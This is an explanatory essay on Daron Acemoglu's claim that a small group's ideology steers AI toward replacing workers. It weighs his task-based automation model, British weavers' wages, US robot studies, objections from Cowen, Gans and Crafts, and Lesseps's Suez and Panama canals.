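# Daron Acemoglu on whether ideology sets the direction of AI, and how that direction could be changed

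## Acemoglu's argument and where he makes it

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that people choose the direction of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning which uses and abilities innovation improves, as distinct from how fast the technology advances. Engineers can build AI to take over a job, to help the person who holds the job, or for purposes that have little to do with work, such as surveillance. He thinks a small, like-minded group currently makes most of these choices and is steering AI towards replacing people, partly because it believes in that goal. He wants governments and the public to push for tools that make workers and citizens more capable.

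Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences with Simon Johnson, also of MIT, and James Robinson "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity" (MIT Sloan). Institutions here are the rules and organisations, from courts and parliaments to trade unions, that determine who may decide what in an economy. Acemoglu has also worked extensively on automation. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, a Fortune interview by Lichtenberg (2026), describes the framework he built with the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which automation can displace labour and also create work. His argument about AI draws on his work on institutions, which is about who holds power and what follows from it, and on his work on automation, which offers a way to estimate how much a given choice of technology harms workers.

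### Automation, new tasks, the labour share and AGI

Automation means giving machines or software tasks that people used to do. Computer-controlled machine tools took over part of a machinist's work, and office software took over part of a clerk's. New tasks are work for people that did not exist until a technology created the need for it. Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Testimony*, a statement to a US Senate committee, illustrates both with Henry Ford's car factories. Ford's electrical machinery took over some manual and craft work, but it also gave blue-collar workers new technical jobs to do, and the industry came to need far more people in design, planning, inspection, quality control and the back office. Such work adds up over time. Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* cites the MIT economist David Autor's finding that six in ten American workers in 2018 held jobs that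 did not exist in 1940.

Acemoglu argues that digital technologies have created too few new tasks for the people they displaced. He does not object to automation itself, and told President Biden's science advisers in June 2023 that "the problem is not that digital technologies have automated work" (Acemoglu 2023). Automation was also rapid in the 1950s and 1960s, but new tasks arrived alongside it and wages rose across the population. Since about 1980, new tasks have not kept pace with automation. In the testimony, he attributes more than half of the rise in American wage inequality, and perhaps as much as three quarters, to automation. These figures come from his own research on industrial robots, office software and similar tools, and he acknowledges that this evidence predates AI. To extend the argument to AI, he relies on a smaller set of early findings, for instance that workplaces with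 many tasks AI could automate were among the first to adopt it in the late 2010s, and reduced their hiring at the same time.

The labour share is the part of national or company income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital in forms such as profit, interest and dividends. In the United States, the owners' share has risen sharply since the 1990s and the labour share has fallen, and Acemoglu considers automation an important reason. Because the labour share can fall while the economy grows, he does not accept growth alone as proof that a technology is serving most people well.

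AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu usually defines it more strictly. In the Senate testimony, AGI means machines that equal or surpass people in all mental tasks, and in a 2026 paper it means machines that exceed all human capabilities. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still be worse than people at many things. OpenAI's definition also refers directly to paid work, so a company that pursues AGI in this sense measures its success by whether its systems outperform people at their jobs.

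### The five premises

The argument comes apart into five premises.

1. AI can develop in several directions, and they have different effects on society. Acemoglu, in *The AI road not taken*, an excerpt from a 2021 essay, uses schools as an example. Developers can automate grading and replace core teaching with online material, or they can build tools that help a teacher adapt a lesson, as it happens, to students who learn in different ways. Both are AI in education, and the demand for teachers falls in one case and rises in the other.

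2. A small, like-minded group makes most of the choices. Acemoglu puts this most bluntly in Social Europe's *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, an essay of June 2026, where he writes of a "handful of people unleashing this technology on the world".

3. An ideal of machines that surpass people guides that group, and not profit or evidence alone. The word "alone" is important here. Acemoglu usually lists commercial motives as well, and his claim is that they do not account for the whole of what the industry does.

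4. The resulting direction is worse for society than an available alternative. This takes two showings: that the present course does harm, and that a better one is technically and economically within reach. His name for the better one is pro-worker AI, meaning AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In the Senate testimony he adds a "pro-citizen" counterpart, which would inform people about public affairs and let them deliberate without manipulation.

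5. Policy and public pressure can change the direction. His standing precedent is industrial Britain, where real wages stagnated or fell for decades after about 1750. Acemoglu (2026), in *Not All Is Well with AI*, a talk at the World Bank, credits the improvement after the 1830s to political reform, organised labour and a change in the technology itself. The market, he says, did not bring it about automatically.

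A person can accept some of these premises and reject others. Someone could think the role of ideology is exaggerated and still agree that AI is heading the wrong way, because an ordinary market failure would be enough to cause that. (A market failure occurs when private incentives lead to a worse result for society than an available alternative.) AI's builders might also sincerely hold an ideology and be right. The claim about ideology changes the diagnosis, and therefore the remedy. If firms automate too much because the tax code favours machines over workers, a legislature can amend the tax code, but it is much harder to change by law what researchers believe their field is for.

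### How the claim developed

Ideology played a modest part in Acemoglu's argument at first. His 2021 essay, which led a forum in Boston Review, relies mainly on standard economics. Acemoglu argues that firms ignore the benefits their inventions bring to others, including workers whose wages a new task would raise, so they invest too little in technologies with such benefits. Researchers and companies also crowd into whichever approach is ahead, even if another would be more productive. He brings in researchers' norms, meaning what they find "acceptable, exciting, and promising", only after these points. The editors' introduction, Boston Review's *Redesigning AI*, lists his remedies as government policy, a redirection of professional and industry norms, and democratic oversight.

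In December of the same year, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) used sharper language in *How AI Fails Us*. They criticised a "dominant vision" of autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields, and said that it tends to concentrate power and decision-making in "an engineering elite". The paper contains premises two and three in outline, five years before the statements that drew most attention.

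*Power and Progress* (2023), which Acemoglu wrote with Johnson, supports the claim with a thousand years of the history of technology and adds a theory of how a few people's vision comes to prevail through persuasion. In his review, *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans called the material on persuasion the book's most interesting contribution but argued that the book's conclusions about AI were wrong. In the slides for Biden's advisers, Acemoglu reduced the matter to two "fundamentally different visions of AI", one of machines smarter and more powerful than most humans and one of machines that complement human abilities.

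In his Senate testimony on November 8, 2023, Acemoglu called for a "pro-human" direction and described the emphasis on general intelligence as a distraction from more useful work. But he directed much of his criticism at commercial priorities such as automation and business models built on data collection and digital advertising. A year later, in Project Syndicate's *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, he warned that the industry's current approach might bring job losses, misinformation and manipulation without any of AI's transformative benefits.

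Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make the most careful version of the claim about ideology in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (February 2026). They give two reasons why pro-worker AI is not the norm. The first is that leading firms see more money in automating expertise than in creating new tasks. The second is that computer science, and the AI community generally, is "gripped by an ideological vision" that treats AGI as the highest goal the field could pursue. They add that, as economists and not philosophers, they have little to say about how to change the ideology of a scientific field. They instead propose nine policy directions, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise.

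It is hard to tell, even from their own summaries, how much influence Acemoglu and his two co-authors think ideology has. The abstract in the Brookings edition says that misaligned incentives, path dependence (the pull of past investments on what gets developed next) and "a pervasive pro-automation ideology" lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI. The abstract of the working-paper version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, lists the same causes but says only that they "may lead to underinvestment". Neither abstract says how much ideology contributes apart from the other causes.

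Acemoglu's solo statements later in 2026 vary in the same way. At the World Bank in May, he listed ideology alongside tax policy, business models, market concentration and the dominance of large companies in AI research. His June essay in Social Europe, a response to Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, has no such list. He writes that "an ideology of control (over humanity)" guides the people behind AI, together with a conviction that machines are uniformly better than humans. This is a stronger charge than the February paper makes. Wanting to control humanity is different from wanting to build machines that exceed people, and he offers no separate evidence in the essay for a desire to control humanity.

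In July he listed causes again in "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", an essay for the first issue of The Humanist Review of AI. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) ran a translation, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), whose summary gives four reasons for the industry's fixation on automation. Two are commercial: the established business of selling software and advertising, and a concentrated market that holds back newcomers. The other two are an ideological attachment to superhuman machines and AGI, and a tendency among technology leaders to underrate human skills. In the World Bank slides, that low opinion of people is a consequence of the ideology, so the last two reasons may be a single cause.

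The July essay is in some tension with the February disclaimer. According to IANS (2026), in *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality*, Acemoglu wrote that the most important tool for steering AI is "not a silver bullet policy" but a change of perspective, a decision to complement human skills. Five months earlier, he and his co-authors had said they had little to offer on how to change a field's ideology. Perhaps he now means a change of perspective in society at large, which is not quite the same as a change of ideology among computer scientists, but it is still close to the measure they had the least to say about.

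Several texts for wider audiences came out around the same time. Acemoglu (2026) made the case in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, published in The Atlantic on July 28. An essay in Nature's World View section followed on August 21, and Dhaka Courier describes it as a very clear statement of his policy programme. His 2026 book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* discusses AI as part of a broader account of politics. He argues that liberal democracy held together because it promised shared prosperity, and that the promise failed in the move to a postindustrial economy. In the book, he also calls for pro-worker AI, a stronger safety net and more redistribution. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that he did not think a liberal democracy could survive if half or more of the population became jobless and felt dispensable.

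Acemoglu has revised his view of what AI can do more than his view of where it is going. In 2023 he told the Senate he did not believe AGI was feasible within the next several decades. In the July 2026 essay, in 虎嗅网's translation, he concedes that the models have since advanced much faster than he and many others expected. A month later he praised AI's mathematical proofs and said that only someone with their "head in the sand" could still call the systems stochastic parrots, a nickname for programs that string together plausible words without understanding. More capable AI makes his argument matter more, but it also challenges one of his reasons for preferring tools that complement people, which is that machine and human intelligence are so different that using one to imitate the other gives poor results.

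In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of daily questions about AI on Twitter, and Gans answered each of them. Gans (2026) reprints both sides in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu asks whose objectives AI serves when its leaders' interests differ so much from those of American workers, let alone people in the developing world. He also argues that if AI matters even half as much as its promoters say, democratic institutions should decide its direction. Gans agrees with much of this. He writes that somebody always chooses the goal that a machine-learning system is trained towards, and that the people in the AI labs are pushing their choices onto everyone else. But he disagrees with Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI systems to safe domains, which he thinks would slow discovery and let only a few people experiment.

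## Does technology have a direction that people choose?

In his World Bank slides, Acemoglu rejects the view, common among economists, that new technology arrives from outside the economy on a path science has already fixed. He describes this view as holding that policy has no influence on what people invent, that most revolutionary technologies are inevitable, and that society always benefits from them, perhaps after a period of turbulence. If that is right, governments can help people adjust to AI but cannot change what kind of AI they get, and the first of the five premises is false.

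Acemoglu's alternative is the theory of directed technical change, which he has developed since the late 1990s. The basic idea goes back to 1932, when the British economist John Hicks argued that when something firms need becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) models two kinds of technology that can do similar work, such as machines that replace workers and tools that make workers more productive. In the model, scientists profit from selling the machines they invent, so they work on the kind that will earn them most. Their profit depends on how many people will use the machine, what its output sells for, how far above cost they can price the machine, and what regulation allows.

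In this model, a shortage of workers has two opposing effects. It shrinks the market for workers' tools, which pushes inventors towards automation, but it also raises the price of what those workers produce, which makes tools for them more valuable. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily the economy can substitute one kind of output for the other. Advances in a field also make the next advance there easier, so the model includes path dependence.

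Acemoglu reviews several tests of the theory. The neatest uses the Union Navy's blockade during the American Civil War, which cut Britain off from the cotton of the American South. British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle, and this created demand for new machines. The economic historian Walker Hanlon found that inventors responded with a sharp rise in patents for spinning machinery, but he found no such rise for weaving or for inventions outside textiles.

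Research on automation supports the same conclusion. As a country's workforce ages, people who can do manual factory work become scarce and firms want more robots. Using data from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015, Acemoglu estimates that 1% more ageing is associated with a long-run shift of about 1.14% towards automation technologies relative to others. The law also has an effect. When Germany's Hartz reforms reduced protection for workers, inventors there produced fewer automation technologies. When the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought about half a million Mexicans to work on its farms, farmers mechanised and farm wages hardly changed.

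This is good evidence against a fixed path but weaker evidence of choice in the sense Acemoglu needs. All these inventors were responding to prices, laws and the supply of labour, and an inventor can do that without any vision of what technology is for. Acemoglu names researchers' beliefs as another influence, as he had in his 2021 essay. But he leaves them out of his estimates because they are hard to measure, and lists "whether this type of bias is indeed present in practice" as a question for future research.

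Acemoglu estimates how far the market's mix of automation and other technologies departs from the best one for society. (He does the same for health care and clean energy.) He assumes that people who lose a job to a machine go on to earn about 15% less, a cost that the automating firm ignores. If so, the ratio of automation to other technologies should be 18% lower than it is, and correcting it would be worth about 1% of consumption. If the loss to workers is half as large, the figures drop to 9% and 0.2%. Acemoglu calls these results suggestive, and they concern technologies that came before today's AI.

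### How automation can raise output and lower wages

To get from inventions to wages, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, each of which goes to either people or machines. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also accounting, transport and sales. In the simplest case every task accounts for an equal, fixed share of the value of output. Two relations follow:

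*labour share = share of tasks that people do*

*average wage = labour share × output per worker*

The second is just arithmetic: wages are the workers' part of output, divided among the workers.

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and output per worker is worth $100 an hour. Workers get 60% of that output, so the average wage is $60. Machines then take over five of the tasks, leaving people with 55. If output per worker rises by 3%, to $103, workers get 55% of it, or about $56.65, and the average wage falls by about 5.6%. If output rises by 10%, they get $60.50, about 0.8% more than before. If output rises by less than about 9.1% (60/55 − 1), the economy produces more but the average worker earns less.

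New tasks have the opposite effect. The model keeps the total at 100, so each new task for people takes the place of an old one that machines were doing. If five new tasks appear alongside the five automated ones, people are back to 60 and their pay rises by the full 3%. If only two appear, people do 57 and the average wage falls by about 2%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines displacement and the arrival of new ones reinstatement. (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's 2026 paper divides technologies more finely, into five categories.)

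The size of the output gain depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the person it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", which are only slightly better than the workers they displace. Their example is automated customer service, which has eliminated jobs and is generally considered poor by customers. A brilliant machine displaces workers too, but it may raise output enough that the remaining workers earn more.

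The labour share exactly matches the share of tasks only in this special case. More generally, it also moves with the cost of labour relative to machines. In every version of the model, though, automation lowers an industry's labour share and new tasks raise it.

Whether automation lowers wages is a much more open question, even in theory. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, accept in a footnote that pay will keep up with average productivity if production has constant returns to scale and firms can buy more capital without driving up its cost. David Autor, who is also one of Acemoglu's co-authors on pro-worker AI, goes further with Kausik in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). They prove that in a competitive economy, wages peak at a labour share that depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, further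 automation reduces it but raises wages. They conclude that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them.

### Weavers' pay in the Industrial Revolution

Acemoglu's main historical case is the British cotton industry, where machines first enriched the weavers and then ruined them. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 hours by about 1795. Weavers still worked by hand, mostly at home, so the extra yarn meant more work for them, and many former spinners took up the trade. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a suggestion that weavers in the golden age of 1780 to 1800 could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

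Then factory owners brought in power looms. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while cotton factory workers' pay stayed at about 120. According to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning 25% less. After inflation, their pay fell by more than half in those 14 years. The industry was booming, having grown from about 1% of British GDP in the early 1780s to 7–8% by 1811–1813. But the factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, while some 240,000 people still worked at handlooms, and Lancashire had no other growing industry to employ them.

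The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him.

The power loom may not explain the whole collapse, however. Piece rates for weaving were already falling after 1800, and in 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, compared with 212,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers kept rising until 1820. Overcrowding in the trade probably explains part of the earlier decline.

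The best-known figures for the economy as a whole come from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. This fits Acemoglu's picture of a bad first phase and a better second one, but Allen's explanation of the recovery doesn't depend on anyone redirecting technology or winning the vote. In his account, the new technology raised profits, the owners saved and invested them, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity.

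That conflicts with Acemoglu's view that political reform, organised labour and a change in technology brought the improvement. He argues in a 2023 interview, Equitable Growth's *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, that eight or nine decades of hardship are too long to dismiss as a transition. He and Johnson date the change in technology to the railways of the 1830s, and think new tasks became widespread only after about 1850. Both explanations predict higher wages at about the same time, so wage figures can't be used to determine which is right.

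Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that workers as a whole lost ground to capital. Using newer estimates of GDP, he finds that output per worker rose by only about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and what workers could buy with their earnings by about 12%. When he calculates the labour share by measuring wages against the prices of what Britain produced, rather than what workers bought, it rises from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44.4%. Crafts attributes the slow growth of wages to slow productivity growth and a population that was growing by more than 1% a year. He writes that economists who want a historical case of labour-saving technology badly damaging labour's share "must look elsewhere". It is risky to treat the weavers as typical of British workers, though nobody disputes what happened to them.

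### Robots and new tasks since 1947

The data for modern America are much better. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement sped up to 0.70% a year and reinstatement slowed to 0.35%, which together reduced labour demand by about 10% over the thirty years.

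Total pay per head of population grew by 2.5% a year in the first period and 1.33% in the second. Most of that slowdown is due to productivity growth, which fell from 2.4% to 1.54% a year. The change in the balance of tasks accounts for less than half as much. This is consistent with the worry about so-so technologies, but it also means poor wage growth is not by itself a sign of too much automation.

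Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in tasks instead of observing them directly. Assuming competitive markets, they counted an unexplained fall in an industry's labour share as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement. If unions grew weaker or employers more powerful, that could show up in their figures as automation. Acemoglu acknowledged part of this problem in a July 2026 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler). He said the work "wasn't that great" because they had lacked good measures of new tasks, and that Autor and his co-authors now have much better data.

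The evidence on industrial robots is more direct. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared US local labour markets by how far their industries had adopted robots. The country added about one robot per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007. According to MIT Sloan, this reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in the average area, compared with areas that had no exposure to robots. The national estimates are smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods. The most exposed areas had not followed different trends before 1990, which makes it more likely that robots caused the reductions.

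Autor found that six in ten American workers in 2018 held jobs unknown in 1940, which shows how much work new technology can create. The history of American farming suggests that this can happen without anyone intending it. Horse-drawn reapers and harvesters helped to cut the labour share in agriculture from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Meanwhile, industry was hiring, and its labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Farmworkers' children could take clerical and technical jobs because the country was also building high schools. Acemoglu says in Social Science Bites' *Daron Acemoglu on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this happened "not out of benevolent planning".

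Employers using the same machines in different ways would be better evidence of choice, and Acemoglu gave Cowen an example. He said that carmakers in Japan and South Korea, and to some extent Germany, redesigned jobs to create many new tasks when they brought in robots, and that American companies did not. If so, managers and institutions made the difference, because the robots were much the same. But he gave no figures, and in 2019 he and Restrepo suggested another reason why robots seemed to have better effects in those three countries than in America. The three countries' workforces were ageing quickly, so robots filled gaps and saved firms more money.

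He has also described how workers can influence such decisions. German firms have works councils, in which employees' representatives discuss new machinery and the training it will require. When shipping containers arrived on the American West Coast, the dockworkers' union bargained over how to reorganise work instead of trying to keep the containers out. Acemoglu says its members ended up with more jobs and higher pay.

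### Cowen's and Gans's objections

Cowen thinks Acemoglu has the history backwards. He quoted the claim in *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* that automation "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity", and replied that automation had created that link. He said that American wages are high and that the labour share, counting pay in company stock, has fallen only from 62 to 60 percent, which he called "hardly a tragedy". He asked how often since the Second World War automation had on the whole reduced real wages in a rich country.

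Acemoglu did not name a country. He answered that the national record reflects many technologies at once, and again credited new tasks with most of the post-war wage growth. The workers whose welding and painting jobs went to robots did lose pay. Cowen objected that the new tasks also came from machines and computers, and Acemoglu agreed "100 percent". Part of the dispute is therefore over the word "automation", because Cowen credits automation with everything that machines have brought, while Acemoglu uses the word only for the replacement of people.

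Cowen and Acemoglu do disagree about the labour share, and Cowen has the stronger case on the size of the fall. Acemoglu asked him to hold the thought but did not return to the figure before they changed subjects. In the task model, a fall from 62% to 60% makes the average wage about 3% lower than it would otherwise be, which is roughly two years of productivity growth at the 1987 to 2017 pace. An average can hide heavy losses for particular groups, as it did with the weavers, but a two-point fall is not evidence of a general disaster.

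Acemoglu also told Cowen that the evidence from firms and industries is "very clear" that automation lowers the labour share. Studies of French firms are more mixed. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, LeLarge and Restrepo (2020) found that firms that adopted robots paid a smaller share of their income to workers. These firms also took on more staff, but their competitors lost so many that employment in the industry fell. In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues found that automation could raise employment even across an industry, because French firms won customers from foreign rivals. Aghion and colleagues warn that a country that restrains automation to protect jobs may lose those jobs to competitors abroad.

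Cowen relied on a newer paper, *Does Automation Lower the Labor Share?*, by Barany, Patel and Siegel. They used French records from 1994 to 2019 to test whether firms that cut routine jobs also saw their labour share fall, as the task model predicts. They found no such pattern, and in some cases the opposite. A firm can cut routine jobs for reasons other than automation, so this is a less direct test than one based on robots. Still, it covers many kinds of automation that studies of robots miss.

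Joshua Gans's 2023 review is often a better guide to the dispute about AI, because Gans accepts that technology has no fixed direction. He finds it compelling that countries where workers had more power made different choices and still had globally competitive businesses. He disputes the forecast for AI, which he thinks depends on the assumptions that AI will bring only small productivity gains and that the firms adopting it will take a short-sighted view of what their workers contribute.

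Against the first, he points out that AI tools had already made programmers up to 50% more productive. He adds that firms have to reorganise to adopt AI, so they will only do it when the gain is large. In the worked example, he expects AI to pass the break-even point. AI has improved a lot since he wrote, and Acemoglu told Cowen that he would now raise his productivity estimates, though "not radically". But a large gain for programmers falls far short of the 9% gain across the whole economy that the example requires.

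Gans disputes the second assumption with a case from Acemoglu and Johnson's own book. AI experts had advised medical schools to stop training radiologists, but demand for radiologists then rose. Gans takes this as a sign that employers understand what their staff are worth. The case also suggests that technology is hard to steer, because people may not know in advance whether a machine will replace workers or help them. The effects of machines were also hard to predict in the cotton industry. After riots in 1779, spinners stopped resisting machinery because weaving and other growing trades absorbed the workers it displaced. Many economists concluded that machines would always be this painless, but forty years later displaced weavers had no other trade to move into.

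Acemoglu's position does not require anyone to judge every invention correctly. He told Cowen that he does not want a regulator to decide which AI counts as pro-worker, and that he hopes for a balance of automation and new tasks. But someone still has to predict which research and incentives will produce more new tasks, and the case of the radiologists is a reason to be cautious about such predictions.

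Employers who created work in the past may not always have done so by choice. Henry Ford is one of Acemoglu's favourite examples of an industrialist who created new work, yet Acemoglu told Social Science Bites that Ford would have been delighted with a technology that needed no workers. He hired so many because the machines of his day could not run a factory without them. Those limits protected workers whether or not their employer cared about them. AI developers now hope to build systems that can do almost any task, and if they succeed, workers will lose that protection. People would then have new tasks only if someone with power over the technology wanted them to.

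## How a small group's vision can steer a technology

Acemoglu's second premise is that a small, like-minded group already has most of this power over AI. *Power and Progress* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) explains how a few people could come to steer a technology that affects everyone.

Their explanation begins with vision, a shared picture of what a technology is for and whom it should serve. Inventors need a vision to decide which problems to work on, which methods to try and which drawbacks to worry about, and sharing one lets them build on each other's work. The book's example is the early steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used engine around 1712, and James Watt improved it half a century later. Both wanted to turn heat into mechanical work, and both condensed steam to create a vacuum, so that air pressure pushed the piston. Jacob Leupold described a high-pressure engine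 in 1720, but the engine builders ignored the idea, and it became standard only in the nineteenth century. (A narrow vision may not be the only reason, since early boilers might have burst under high pressure.) Acemoglu and Johnson add that the builders did not consider the young children who went to work in coal mines drained by steam pumps.

### From prestige to decisions

A vision has little effect until other people act on it. In a column in the Taipei Times (2024), Acemoglu argues that they do so largely because of status. It makes sense to learn from people who have succeeded, and good practice spreads faster when everyone does. This becomes a problem when status follows wealth. The more status wealth brings, he thinks, the more people will listen to a hedge fund billionaire rather than a master carpenter, even about carpentry. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking interview *Our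 Thousand Year Struggle Over Technology and Prosperity*, Johnson says more simply that technology leaders have so much control "because we allow them to have those positions".

People with prestige can shape decisions when they also influence the agenda, the money and the institutions. Acemoglu and Johnson's modern example is American banking. In the early 2000s finance earned more than 40% of all US corporate profits, and officials accepted the bankers' view that bigger banks were more efficient. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, officials also accepted that saving the other big banks, with few conditions, would save the economy. The bankers could not force anyone to agree. Johnson, who was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2007–08, told Edwards (2025), in *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap*, that he sees the same deference towards the technology industry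 today. But officials may have rescued the banks because the argument for doing so was good. It is hard to tell from the outcome alone whether people were persuaded by a speaker's prestige or reasons.

The last part of the theory concerns the people left out of the decision. In 2018 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the site would favour posts from friends and family over those from news organisations. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, Zuckerberg, his chief operating officer and a few other senior people made that decision for almost 2.5 billion users, and it mainly spread misinformation. They think people can make such decisions without being cynical. Powerful people can convince themselves that whatever suits them is good for everyone, and nobody involved in the decision has a reason to correct them.

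Zuckerberg controlled the company, though, so he did not need to persuade his users, and "persuasion" seems too weak a word for that control. Crooked Timber's *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024), a blog post defending the book, concedes that the term sounds "wishy-washy" and suggests reading it as a mixture of social influence and control of the agenda. On this reading, well-connected people don't win every argument, but an idea they dislike will have great difficulty spreading. This version is easier to test, because researchers can count someone's followers and connections before they know whose idea won.

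### Lesseps at Suez and Panama

The book's main case is Ferdinand de Lesseps, a French diplomat with no training as an engineer. The French reformer Henri de Saint-Simon had taught that "men of genius" should lead society through science and industry, and his followers went to Egypt in 1833 hoping to dig a canal at Suez. Egypt's ruler, Mohammed Ali, always refused. Lesseps succeeded because he had befriended Ali's son, Mohammed Said, when Said was a teenager. When Said came to power in 1854, Lesseps, who had left the diplomatic service after a quarrel with his government, hurried to Egypt and soon had permission to build.

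Lesseps insisted on a canal at sea level because locks, the chambers that raise and lower boats between stretches of water, would slow ships down. In 1858 he offered 400,000 shares at 500 francs each, slightly more than an average French person earned in a year. About 23,000 people bought shares, 21,000 of them French. He had spoken at twenty meetings in Britain the year before, but no British investor bought any. Said took the remaining 177,000. His government also forced peasants to dig for less than half the market wage. At any time about 60,000 of them were working on the canal or travelling to and from it.

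After Said died, his successor turned against the arrangement. The French emperor, who was related to Lesseps by marriage, arbitrated the dispute. He let Egypt withdraw the forced labour but made it pay generous compensation. Two French engineers then designed dredging machines that did most of the remaining work. The canal opened in 1869 after ten years instead of six, and by 1880 the shares had more than quadrupled in value.

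By then Lesseps was planning a canal through Panama, which he had never visited. He called an international congress in Paris in May 1879 and chose many of the delegates himself. The Americans wanted a canal with locks through Nicaragua. Critics of the Panama route warned that it would need more digging, cost 50% more and expose workers to disease for longer. When the debate began to go against him, Lesseps spoke without notes about Suez, where money, machines and medical help had arrived when he needed them. A majority voted for his plan.

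The congress expected the canal to cost about 1.2 billion francs. A technical commission that went to Panama with Lesseps cut the estimate to 847 million, and Lesseps, on a boat to the United States, cut it to about 650 million. He then raised only 300 million by selling shares. His company spent more than 1.5 million francs on getting good press coverage, and over 100,000 people applied for shares, asking for twice as many as he was selling.

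The route crossed a mountain range and a river prone to flooding. The French dug out at least 50 million cubic metres in eight years, more than the congress had expected the whole canal to need. One expert later estimated that digging down to sea level would have taken about two centuries. Yellow fever and malaria spread through the camps, and some 22,000 people died. Lesseps dismissed the reports of disease as disinformation from his enemies. Three experts, two of them working for his company, concluded that a sea-level canal was impossible, but he did not accept locks until October 1887. The company failed a little over a year later, after investors had put in around a billion francs.

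### What one case can show

Suez and Panama make a good comparison because Lesseps brought the same beliefs, French expertise and capital to a different landscape. His record at Suez helped him win a vote even though he was losing the argument on engineering, and his investors had no good way to check what he told them. The case shows that prestige can lead people to back a bad plan even when experts have publicly explained its flaws.

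The Panama story can't show how often a confident leader's vision ends in disaster. Acemoglu and Johnson chose a famous failure, and a fair count would include all the confident leaders who turned out to be right. Lesseps himself had been right at Suez, where, as the economist Tim Harford points out, everyone had also said a canal would be impossible. Someone who bought Panama shares in 1880 was trusting the man with the best record in canal building over experts who resembled the ones he had already proved wrong. In the Taipei Times column, Acemoglu answers that Lesseps was "tremendously lucky" at Suez because the dredging technology arrived just in time. But an investor in 1880 could not easily have told whether Lesseps had succeeded through luck or foresight.

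Others besides Lesseps preferred a sea-level canal. After the United States took over the project, it consulted an international board of engineers, most of whom again recommended a sea-level canal, according to *Digging Across Panama*, an article from America's National Endowment for the Humanities. Perhaps Lesseps's vision still influenced experts after his disgrace, or perhaps the question was harder than it looks now. The Americans eventually chose locks and an artificial lake, and opened the canal in 1914.

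Lesseps was also right that the canal was worth building. In *The Big Ditch*, Maurer and Yu find that it brought large economic benefits for its first 25 years, despite huge delays and cost overruns. His mistakes were choosing the wrong design and refusing to change it. Acemoglu mainly objects that AI's developers have the wrong goal, so the Panama example supports his argument less directly than *Power and Progress* suggests.

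The case is stronger evidence for having someone outside the project who can stop it or replace its leaders. The Americans also made serious mistakes early on, including setting off a yellow fever epidemic, but politicians at home noticed and replaced the people in charge. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the Americans had recently learned how to control mosquitoes. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that the French could have cut the death rate by an order of magnitude with methods that European armies already used in the tropics, if they had been willing to dig more slowly.

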